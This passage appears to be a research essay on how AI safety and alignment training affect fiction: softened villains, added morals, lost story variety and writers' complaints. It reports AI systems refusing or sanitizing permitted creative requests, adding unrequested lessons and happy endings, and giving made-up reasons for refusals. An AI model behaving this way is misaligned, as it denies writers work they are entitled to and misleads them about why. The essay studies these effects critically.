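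The same change raised the share of the immoral characters' lines flagged by a safety classifier from 0.30% to 0.69%. The share more than doubled, but over 99% of the lines were still unflagged, so most of what the model had been leaving out was apparently harmless by the classifier's standard. The classifier judged each line with the turns before it and would not have caught a persuasive effect that builds up over a long conversation.

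The most useful result for a novelist may be that characters' goals and moral beliefs deteriorated most as Jun and colleagues added immoral characters to a scene, while surface traits such as extraversion held up well. So a model might keep the husband's charm and his jokes about the neighbors but lose his conviction that he is the injured party. Firmer instructions may not help much. Telling Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its average for immoral scenes only from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowered its average for moral ones.

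In both of these benchmarks, the judge has to infer softening from a general description. Test designers can also specify the forbidden change. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models keep to their assigned roles under pressure from users, includes an undead king, Lord Malachar, who must stay menacing and reject any offer of redemption, friendship or alliance. A similar rule for the husband ("he never regrets anything") would make the remorseful last paragraph a clear failure.

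### Unrequested morals

A model can keep a character intact but soften the story around him by making the language more polite or adding a lesson. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) looks for both in the output of one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Its 24 prompts combine four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) with three sensitive subjects (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus) and three benign ones (people aging backward, a book that rewrites itself and making breakfast).

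In each conversation, Li and colleagues sent messages intended to provoke particular faults. To test for tone policing, which they define as moderating the emotional register of the writing, they asked the model to rewrite a character's dialogue in slang. To test for moralizing, they said they wanted the hero to realize that lying was the only way to save the day. The three researchers then decided by majority vote whether each fault was present. They found moralizing in 25% of the conversations, tone policing in 20.8%, and excessive agreement with the user in 91.7%.

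The moralizing appeared in 42% of the conversations on benign subjects and 8% of those on sensitive ones, the opposite of what we would expect if caution about harm caused it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model gives shorter, more guarded answers about sensitive subjects, which leaves less room for moralizing. Another possibility is that the request about lying stands out more in benign stories, because the lie may be the only moral question in a story about breakfast but is a minor one in a story about a serial killer.

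Both explanations may be unnecessary, because the percentages represent 5 out of 12 conversations and 1 out of 12. With so few conversations, a gap at least this wide in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for moralizing and 0.63 for tone policing, and averaged 0.39 across the study's five faults. Half of the prompts asked for folktales or children's books, which traditionally have a moral, so people can reasonably differ about whether the user had asked for one.

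The test also provides little evidence about dark fiction, because none of the provoking messages requested a harsher scene, and a model that resists slang may not resist cruelty. A better version would request an angrier speech or a bleaker ending and check whether the model wrote it.

### Endings, conflict and mood

The chapter could keep the husband in character in every line and still end with his arrest and his wife's happy new life. Researchers have to measure the plot to detect that kind of softening.

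Jun and colleagues scored storyline quality, meaning how natural and engaging the narrative is. In OLMo's immoral scenes, this score rose from 26.66 to 39.95 after preference training, while fidelity to the characters fell by half. The overall average, which also includes a score for how human the characters seem, rose from 15.37 to 17.79. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had become better at writing villains. A reader might agree, since the scenes flowed better, unless they knew what the characters were supposed to be like.

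But an engaging story can be cheerful or bleak, so this score doesn't measure whether plots became gentler. Yi and colleagues labeled the emotional tone of the original scenes as 47.3% negative, 31.8% positive and 20.9% neutral, but they scored the models' versions only for character fidelity. Labeling the tone of those versions too could have shown whether the models made the scenes lighter.

Measuring a whole story would take more work. Readers could rate the mood of each page from −3 to 3 to trace the story's emotional arc, or the rise and fall of feeling. A chapter rated −3, 2, −1, −3 has a strong arc, and one rated −1, 0, 0, 1 is nearly flat. To measure conflict, readers could note who opposes whom and whether anyone suffers a lasting loss. A happy ending isn't a fault in itself, and many users want one, so the prompts should specify the ending and researchers should count how often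 the model follows it. To distinguish softening from weak writing, they would also need the model's grim stories on a subject that no policy covers, such as a failed harvest.

### Partial answers instead of refusals

These measurements matter more now because developers have been training models to refuse less and to give partial answers. In older refusal training, a model had to judge from the prompt whether the user meant harm, then either comply or decline. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method that evaluates the answer instead. The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy. Then, in reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for being helpful, including indirectly, such as by offering a safer alternative. It also receives penalties for unsafe content, with larger penalties for more severe content.

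OpenAI compared GPT-5, trained this way, with its earlier model o3. It reports that GPT-5 was safer on prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, and that its remaining failures were less severe. It also reports that GPT-5 was much more helpful, because it replaced flat refusals with safe redirections and partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also aims to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

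This seems like a clear improvement for requests that involve dangerous knowledge. If a thriller writer asks for a scene in which a character builds a bomb, the model can describe the tension, the shaking hands and the smell of the garage, and the scene loses almost nothing if the recipe stays vague. In principle, the husband's chapter should benefit too. It contains nothing that a reader could use to hurt anyone, so a model that judges the text has less reason to object than one that guesses at the user's motives.

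Whether training encourages softening depends on what the policy counts as unsafe. If unrepentant cruelty carries even a small penalty, the model has an incentive to soften it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chapter as requested earns 10 points for helpfulness and loses 3 for its content, while a version with a remorseful ending earns 8 and loses none. The softened chapter then scores highest, with 8 points against 7 for the requested version and 1 for a refusal. This softening removes the point of the chapter, whereas the story could spare the detail left out of the bomb scene.

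A refusal rate doesn't count softened stories. Suppose an older model receives 100 borderline requests for fiction, refuses 20 and writes the other 80 as asked. Its successor refuses 2, softens 25 and writes 73 as asked. The refusal rate falls from 20% to 2%, but fewer writers get the story they wanted. Some of the 25 writers who get softened stories may prefer a milder scene to none, and a writer can often restore a missing paragraph herself.

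## Does alignment training make stories more alike?

Suppose 25 writers each ask for an unrepentant villain, and each gets one who repents. The stories are softer than the writers wanted and also more alike. Researchers detect this similarity by measuring a model's *output diversity*, which is how much its answers to the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or plot.

### Counting different stories

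Suppose a model writes the novelist's chapter ten times. In nine versions the husband repents at the end, and in the tenth his wife leaves while he is still complaining about her.

One way to measure the variety is to compare the chapters in pairs. A program turns each chapter into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then scores the similarity of all 45 pairs, where 1 means the same and about 0 means unrelated, and averages the scores. This takes little compute, but an average of 0.6 means little unless we know how similar ten chapters by human writers would be.

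Researchers can also count distinct answers, as *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does for prompts that should have many good ones. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), a model answers each prompt ten times, a classifier groups equivalent answers, and the score is the number of groups. The ten chapters would probably score 2. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the classifier was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers that people had labeled for equivalence.

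The ten chapters would also score 2 if five husbands repented and five wives left, although that set is more varied. The effective number of plots accounts for how common each plot is. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each plot's share of the stories. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.325 and the effective number is e^0.325, or about 1.4, so the chapters are about as varied as a set with 1.4 equally common plots. A related measure is the chance that two stories picked at random have the same plot. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applies this measure to characters' names.

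| Ten chapters | Distinct plots | Effective number of plots | Chance that two share a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with one plot, one with another | 2 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Five with each of two plots | 2 | 2 | 44% |
| All different | 10 | 10 | 0% |

All of these counts require someone to decide when two plots are the same. Counting different words avoids that decision but can give the opposite result. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) gave story prompts to Olmo 3, an open model. Further training made its stories more varied in wording, with that score rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more alike in meaning, with the score for varied meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

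### A lighthouse in every other story

Current models can be very repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models for a story 20,000 times, using five prompts such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, more than a quarter contained someone called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

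The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Stories that amateurs had posted on Reddit were close to the novels.

A model given a prompt with no details tends to write its default story, and the novelist's request is specific enough that a lighthouse keeper is unlikely to appear. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behavior with more complex prompts, but they left those for later work. They used small models to save money. Larger models may be no more varied. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 leading models from 2025 and found that the larger models in a family were often less varied than the smaller ones. All 20 produced less variety than human writers did.

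Different companies' models also tend to give the same answers as each other, though researchers disagree about how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known paper to raise this concern. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters: time as a river and time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. The effective number of images was 6.23 across all answers, some of which offered several metaphors. Among answers that used only one metaphor, it was 1.86, which is less variety than two equally common images would give.

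Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and used answers to unrelated prompts as the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also object to that baseline. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs passed the 0.8 threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas, because both answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. Neither team collected metaphors from people, many of whom might also compare time to a river.

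This criticism matters more for how to reduce the repetition than for how much there is. The models do produce other images, though rarely, which suggests that better prompts might be enough. If the models could produce only two images, developers would have to retrain them to get a third.

### The same model before and after training

To see what alignment training changes, researchers compare an aligned model with the base model it came from.

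*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early comparison, tested the base and aligned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each model continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between continuations was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned one. This is weak evidence about fiction because the prompt was biographical, and a model that has learned to get facts right should repeat itself about a real computer scientist. The similarity score was also based on shared words.

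In Mohammadi's other main test, which was closer to fiction, both models invented 100 customers and wrote each one's review of a coffee machine. The aligned model's customers were nearly all women aged 28 to 35, from only three countries, and nearly all of them loved the machine. The base model's customers ranged from children to people of almost 70, and some disliked the machine.

The most careful evidence on creative writing comes from West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 and aligned versions of it for four-line poems on everyday subjects. For the human judgments, they used the 70-billion-parameter base model and two aligned versions, Meta's own and Tulu, and took five random poems from each model on each of four subjects: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

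People recruited online saw two poems at a time and picked the more original one, the more pleasant one or the one they preferred. Each question had its own task, so that one wouldn't influence another. There were 12 contests of 15 poems each, with 720 comparisons in all. A statistical model then ranked the poems in each contest.

| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
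|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's aligned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One coffee poem from the base model begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while Tulu's begins "Rich aroma fills the air". People tended to prefer more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). Developers train models on what people prefer, which West and Potts suggest favors pleasant writing over original writing.

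With only four subjects, the evidence is stronger for originality than for pleasantness. If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four originality contests about 1% of the time, so its lead is probably real. But a model that was just as pleasant as the others would still lose all four pleasantness contests about 20% of the time. The contests also judged single poems, so they would not detect a model that wrote one original poem over and over.

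The aligned models' poems about coffee and the weather were less original, although no harm policy restricts those subjects. Avoiding forbidden subjects therefore can't explain the difference.

### Which part of the training does it?

The loss of variety counts toward the expressive cost of harm policies if it comes from safety training, but it is a side effect of making models useful if it comes from training them to follow instructions. Researchers can look for the source by testing a model after each stage of training, but the results differ between models.

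Like Jun and colleagues in their test of villains, Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of a model from successive training stages. They tested three lines of Olmo 3. The Think line reasons before it answers, and the Instruct line answers directly. Both went through training on sample replies, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks such as math. The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table shows how much of the base model's variety of meaning each stage removed or restored.

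| Line | Sample replies | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety at the first stage, when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models. Instruct was trained on examples from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but it lost more in preference training. So the choice of examples seems to matter at least as much as the method. The order of the stages also matters, because a stage that comes after a large loss has little variety left to remove.

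Other results point to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work on narrative writing in which variety fell most at that stage. West and Potts had their models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could exploit predictable players. At 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, compared with 21 for the version trained only on sample replies and 34 for the version with preference training. But training on sample replies can also reduce variety a lot. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that the worst stage differs between families of models, and also that some models end up too varied for their task.

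Preference training makes stories more alike partly because people like familiar text. When two answers are equally correct, annotators tend to choose the one a base model would be more likely to write. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more of their judgments doesn't help, since even a perfect record of their taste would favor conventional answers.

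Alignment training can make a slightly preferred plot much more common. According to Mohammadi, Llama 2 was trained to maximize its score from models of human preference, minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the original model. The best possible model under such a goal gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model makes the husband repent in half of its chapters, and repentance scores 0.3 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds of repentance rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20, and he repents in 95% of chapters. Real training may produce a much smaller shift, but in the same direction.

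The score for Llama 2 combined one model for helpfulness with another for safety, and the formula amplifies both. As with villains, the cleanest test would be to repeat the training without the safety part. In Olmo 3's stories, the base model has 6.9 effective plots and the aligned one has 2.6. If a model aligned without safety training had 3.0 (an invented figure), safety training would account for 0.4 of the 4.3 lost plots, or about 9%. Karouzos and colleagues studied existing versions, in which a single stage can mix safety examples with other training data, so the real third figure can't be worked out from their results.

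Hamilton and Mimno looked for the cause in the training data. Of the 78,958 stories used to train OLMo 3 after its base training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the sample replies to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. So a small group of stories strongly influenced what the model writes.

Much of the rest was fan fiction, crude humor and adult material, which OLMo 3 rarely produces. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content and toward the "safest" stories it has seen. If they are right, caution about harm could narrow even harmless stories, and the coffee poems would no longer be evidence against safety training as a cause. They haven't tested the idea, and the evidence in their own figures is mixed. WildGuardMix, a collection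 of safety examples, had the highest share of the 11 words, at 22.8%, but with only 101 stories it supplied about 23 of the 3,053.

For now, it seems likely that most of the loss comes from ordinary training in helpfulness, with an unknown share from safety.

### Is the extra variety worth having?

Defenders of aligned models can reply that a base model's output is varied partly because the model is bad at the task. Asked for a chapter, it may write a book review, a list of chapter titles or a page that stops making sense, and a program that measures variety would count each as a distinct answer.

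*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the variety and quality of answers to real users' requests. The base version of Llama 3 gave 8.13 distinct answers out of ten, and the aligned version gave 2.58. But an automatic scorer rated the aligned answers 7.62 on average and the base answers 1.28. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 lost 63% of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero version kept nearly all of the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

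Some of the lost variety was therefore not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by looking only at correct answers. After they removed the wrong answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained in one test of following instructions, compared with only 38% in a programming test. They couldn't do the same for stories, which have no correct answer.

The quality scores may also be biased toward familiar writing. Wang and colleagues used a scorer trained on human preferences, and GPT-4.1 mini, itself an aligned model, judged Olmo 3's stories. If annotators prefer pleasant, familiar writing, the scores probably favor it too, and a good story may score lower for the strangeness that alignment removed. Incoherent pages surely deserve their lower scores, but expert readers would need to check whether pages that are strange but good are scored fairly.

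### Getting the variety back

Wang and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of the base and aligned models by having them write together. A simple program chooses which model supplies each next word. In the version that worked best, the aligned model handles punctuation and formatting. Elsewhere, the program checks the probability of the base model's most likely next word. If it falls below a chosen threshold, many continuations are plausible, and the base model supplies the word. Otherwise the aligned model does. After "He looked down at his hands and", the base model might have dozens of plausible next words, so it would supply the next one, and the husband might not repent. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

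The base model contributed most near the start of an answer. This fits a finding in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, that alignment narrows a model's choices most sharply at the beginning. Base models' choices also narrow as they write, since each sentence limits what can follow.

Four expert annotators compared the joint system with an aligned model working alone. They found the joint system's answers more varied in 79% of cases on NoveltyBench's prompts and 64% on users' requests. They also rated its quality higher on a five-point scale, at 4.04 against 2.83 on NoveltyBench's prompts and 3.83 against 3.44 on users' requests. An automatic scorer had rated the two systems almost equal. However, the annotators' agreement about variety was only modest, and most of the answers they judged were not long stories. For long stories, Wang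 and colleagues relied on automatic measures, which showed more variety in turning points and emotional intensity at similar quality.

The method requires access to both models, and the companies behind the leading chatbots generally don't offer the base versions. It also uses a model without safety training for part of the writing, so Wang and colleagues recommend adding a content filter. That filter might block the novelist's chapter, even if the method made it more varied.

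Changing the prompt is an easier remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with their probabilities and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The novelist could ask for five versions of the husband's voice this way. The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for many answers at once worked about as well or better, although its tests weren't about fiction.

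Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model generates text can't solve the problem alone, while Schaeffer and colleagues report that prompting reliably increases variety. The two findings are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues changed whether the model reasoned before answering but didn't ask it for alternatives. Their model may still have been able to write other stories, but rarely did so without being asked.

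Banning the favorite answer works less well. Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated 44,782 stories with 20 models and tried several ways to stop the names from repeating. When they listed names to avoid, the models settled on new favorites, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. A better method was to have the model write the story with blanks for the names, suggest several sets of names, and choose among them with a penalty for names it had already used often. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. But it changes only the names, so the stories can still repeat the same kinds of characters, such as lighthouse keepers.

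### When people write with a model

Readers mostly see fiction that people have written, edited or at least chosen, and a writer can cut a stock element that a model suggests, such as a lighthouse. The effect on a culture therefore depends on how much of the sameness in a model's stories remains in work that people write with it.

In the best-known experiment on this, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers of short stories get ideas from a language model while others worked alone. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the help raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this kind of outcome a social dilemma, because each writer gains while the range of stories shrinks. Karouzos and colleagues cite a similar finding that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with less distinct ideas.

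These results don't show that alignment caused the similarity. Writers who all take ideas from one source might produce more similar stories whatever the source, even a base model or a popular book of writing prompts. To separate the two causes, an experiment needs a group that writes with a less aligned model.

Padmakumar and He (2024) compared essays that people wrote alone, with GPT-3, and with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were less varied than those written alone, while those written with GPT-3, which lacked that training, were not significantly less varied. Most of the difference came from the model's sentences, and the parts that people wrote themselves stayed about as varied. If the same is true of fiction, a novelist who takes ideas from the model but writes every sentence herself may produce work less like other writers'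 than one who pastes in its paragraphs, though Doshi and Hauser's result suggests that borrowed ideas also make stories more alike.

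## What do writers say refusals cost them?

Interviews, surveys and online complaints can show whether writers reworded a refused request, wrote the scene themselves or dropped it. They describe what writers lose in more detail than benchmarks do, but they are poor evidence of how common those losses are.

### Edited before the first draft

Some of the most detailed complaints come from comedians. For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten took part at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten joined later sessions online. In each three-hour workshop, the comedians wrote alone with ChatGPT or Google's Bard for about 45 minutes, then filled in questionnaires about the tool and discussed it as a group for an hour. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they had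 no obvious reason to exaggerate Bard's faults. But they expected complaints about censorship and asked about it, which may have prompted some of the complaints.

The comedians objected partly to the timing of the moderation. Comedy writers often write material that is too crude or cruel and cut it later. One comedian said the models start cutting "before you have a chance to explore". Another pointed out that writers who dislike something a model produces can leave it out, and a third wanted performers to control the filters.

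A comedian may want to write offensive jokes in drafts without wanting to tell them on stage. The finished routine might be no harsher than what the model would allow, but a refusal would still deprive the comedian of the drafts that lead to it. Comparing only finished work would miss that loss.

Mirowski and colleagues identify seven of the 20 as frustrated that they couldn't write sexual, dark or offensive material. The other 13 may have been frustrated too, since not everyone in a group discussion is asked every question. A comedian who writes dark material said that the chatbot responded as if there were a suicide risk and stopped helping, which ended the writing session. The same caution might protect someone in real danger.

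Several comedians had trouble writing from minority perspectives. One asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion instead. Another then asked for a monologue by a white man, and the model wrote it. A third said the model removed the gay language from their material. A fourth had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist", and thought people of color would run into this more often because they have more reason to write about such subjects. If these accounts are typical, rules meant to protect minorities can stop them from writing about their own lives. The two monologues are only one pair of prompts, though, and testing for a pattern takes an audit like that of Proebsting, Anigboro and Crawford (2024).

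The comedians also thought the jokes were bad. One compared them to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Most thought different moderation would solve some of their problems, but they didn't think it would make the models funny, because a model has no personal experience to draw on and no information about who is in the audience.

The writers gave the chatbots an average of 54.6 out of 100 for how well they supported creative work, where 50 is mediocre. The score covers the whole experience, so we can't use it to work out how much of the disappointment came from moderation. Researchers could compare scores for filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, but they would need more people. With two groups of ten and scores this spread out, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 points.

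### Fighting the happy ending

The comedians mostly described their experiences afterward. In *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models*, Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023) also recorded what writers asked for and what they got. They recruited 17 students from five graduate writing programs in the United States, who wrote 30 stories with GPT-3.5 between February and July 2023. For each story, the student supplied a plot, the model wrote a draft, and the student had up to three hours to revise it with a chatbot's help.

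In one published exchange, a student asked for more detail in a sex scene between two friends, and the model refused outright, saying that this would be inappropriate for a general audience. Another student asked for a description of the apartment of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist". The model objected to the stereotype and described a bohemian apartment, with colorful tapestries, that could belong to almost anyone.

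In other exchanges, the model softened the story. In a horror story, an alligator that had attacked the heroine looked sad, as if it regretted the attack. The student asked for alligators that were "unreadable and neutral". The alligator's remorse resembles the husband's, but no harm policy requires an animal to show remorse, so the softening looks more like a general habit of reassuring the reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that safety training interferes with dark themes, but they had no base model to compare with GPT-3.5.

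In a survey after the writing sessions, several students complained that the model's stories ended with a lesson. One thought the model confused a satisfying ending with a happy one. Another had wanted a witty, wistful story about death and kept getting sugary ones.

The students could rewrite these passages, and often did. In half of the stories, they kept less than 35% of the model's first draft, though they also discarded text because it was clichéd or because they preferred their own prose. One student said that working with the model felt like fighting it. Another often went along with the model's version because going back to edit was unpleasant. If some writers give in like this, the softened version reaches readers under a human author's name, which weakens any argument that writers will put back whatever a cautious model leaves out.

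### Rewording and giving up

Writers also lose time, and some may stop asking. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of both in Reddit discussions about moderation in six tools that generate text, images or both, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They searched seven forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", found 5,185 posts and kept the 1,123 that were relevant. They then sorted a random 130 of these, along with their 3,839 comments, by theme.

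Users of all six tools complained that moderation ignored the creative context, treating horror and fantasy as violent and romance as sexual. One argued that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting. Others said the tools blocked material that would be acceptable on network television or in books for young teenagers. Some users praised the filters, for example for preventing fake pornographic images of real people. Gao and colleagues found that the systems generally blocked malicious requests.

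A ChatGPT user complained about having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which left few messages for the actual work. Asking the model for a reason often didn't help, because the reason it gave could be made up. Gemini refused to write one user a script for a relaxation video with hypnosis and finger snaps, on the grounds that hypnosis could be dangerous and was a job for professionals.

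Repeated attempts can also put an account at risk. One user of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, waited five months to recover a banned account. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 tools and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action. Most of those appeal processes were for restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

Writers who fear losing their accounts have a good reason not to test the limits. The study's only evidence that people do stop asking is one comment from a former DALL-E user, who would think of an idea, become afraid of triggering a warning, and end up "just not trying anything". The University of Chicago's news report on the study quotes a shortened version of the comment without naming the tool. The comment shows how self-censorship can happen, but it concerns images and doesn't show how many fiction writers do the same.

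Gao and colleagues may have missed many of the writers most likely to have given up. They left out the forum for NovelAI, a fiction tool, because it had almost no moderation to discuss. They therefore would not have heard from writers there who had switched to NovelAI to escape other tools' filters. People who quit AI tools altogether have even less reason to post about them.

### Are the complaints out of date?

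The workshops and the student stories used models from 2023, so they are outdated as evidence of how current models behave. Developers have since trained newer models to refuse less. More recent sources are less detailed, but they suggest that similar complaints have continued.

*Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) analyzed users' reviews of AI apps. Of the opinions on content policies, 55% were negative and 28% positive. 23% of users complained that censorship kept them from creating mature or violent narratives, while 6% thought the filters let too much through. These percentages describe people who chose to write about moderation, and most satisfied users probably never think about it.

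*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of chat assistants about their frustrations and received 170 written answers. One theme was that models refuse legitimate requests or sanitize creative output. The question was open-ended, so unlike the comedians, these users probably raised the subject themselves.

Threads on OpenAI's community forum from 2025 and January 2026 include "Content Policy Conflict - Makes no sense", which has 25 replies, and a request to allow artistic depictions of tobacco, which has three. Several others come from developers who couldn't publish their customized chatbots. People were still complaining about the policies, but few of these threads were about fiction, and a support forum mostly attracts people with a problem.

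Complaints could also become rarer without any improvement for writers. If developers replace refusals with softened stories, some users will stop complaining about censorship because they no longer recognize it. Repeating the comedians' workshop with current models would help detect this, especially if the researchers compared each request with the reply instead of relying on the comedians to notice what was missing.

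### Writers who don't want the help

Many writers would never ask a chatbot for anything, so refusals don't affect them directly. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 people who had been paid for fiction at least once. Of the 54 who were both queer and disabled, 72% called the effects of generative AI very negative, as did 52% of a comparison group of 75 other writers. The queer and disabled writers also earned less from writing, with a median of $695.50 against $3,000 for the comparison group.

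Lamb and colleagues closely studied the written comments of 16 of the queer and disabled writers. These writers saw AI as unhelpful to their goals, a threat to their already unstable careers, and unethical because developers had trained it on copyrighted books without permission.

These answers complicate the comedians' complaint about minority voices. Looser rules may better serve minority writers who use the models, but a writer who thinks the models are built on stolen work may see one that writes queer characters freely as a more capable competitor.

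*Our Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* (Mizrach, 2026) found similar hostility among 5,202 respondents, many of them from fan fiction communities. Many wanted to do the writing themselves. One respondent, whose partner gave them a ChatGPT subscription for their birthday, had never felt more "misunderstood or disrespected".

Some writers in the survey also censored themselves for a reason unrelated to refusals. Nearly half of the respondents worried that readers would mistake their work for AI writing. To avoid accusations, some used simpler words, cut their em dashes or added deliberate mistakes. Relaxing the harm policies wouldn't help these writers, who don't use AI.

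Neither survey shows how common these views are among writers in general. Lamb and colleagues recruited through writers' online communities and the first author's social media account. This is probably why 63% of their sample was LGBTQ+, compared with 12% in a survey by the Authors Guild, a US writers' organization. Mizrach's survey was run by Ellipsus, a company that offers a writing tool without AI and attracts writers who want one. Writers who reject AI could still lose something to refusals as readers, if other people use AI to write the books they read.

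### When a refusal is useful

Some writers who use AI may benefit when it refuses their requests. In *Beyond Compliance*, 22 writers each brought three ordinary requests from work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to refuse them all. It refused each request in several tones, from romantic to insulting, so each writer read at least 18 refusals. The refusals gave two reasons, that the model lacked human experience and that relying on AI was inappropriate, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to collect details.

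Some writers found the refusals useful. One had intended to edit whatever the model produced, but decided to look for other people's experiences to make the work more realistic. Another had wanted new ideas but decided to think harder about their existing ones. A third wanted refusals for every creative task, as a way to grow. Others found them annoying or discouraging. One disliked being refused when the idea was already clear. Another worried about giving up if a refusal came at the start, when the idea was still vague.

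These refusals encouraged the writer to do the work herself, whereas a refusal based on a harm policy, such as one to write the husband's chapter, implies that the work is unacceptable. They also came with explanations and alternatives, which the participants wanted, while some of the Reddit users had received only "I can't assist with that request".

Still, the refusal might lead the novelist to write a better chapter. The experiment can't settle whether that happens, because the writers knew in advance that the model would refuse, and the researchers recorded their immediate reactions, not what they went on to write. Even if it does happen, writers who want this kind of push could get it from an optional setting, without the model refusing everyone else.

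### From complaints to numbers

One believable account is enough to show that a kind of loss exists. The comedians' remarks about unpublishable drafts, for instance, reveal a loss that no refusal benchmark would detect. But a collection of such accounts can't show how often the loss occurs, because that depends on how many people keep quiet. Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot to write fiction and researchers find complaints from 100 of them. Very different situations could produce that number:

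| Share of writers who meet a refusal | Share of those who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 100 |

Interviews and small surveys have a similar problem. The workshops and the student study recruited people willing to write with AI, who have more chances to encounter a refusal than most writers do. The surveys by Lamb and Mizrach attracted many people who avoid AI and so have little or no chance to encounter one. Combining the two kinds of study wouldn't balance them, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

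Writers are also unreliable about causes. Some of the Reddit users blamed moderation when their stories came out bland or upbeat, but Gao and colleagues attributed this mainly to developers training models toward widely accepted opinions. The distinction matters far more to a company deciding whether to relax a harm policy than to a novelist deciding whether to keep using a chatbot, because a looser filter won't fix a problem that comes from training.

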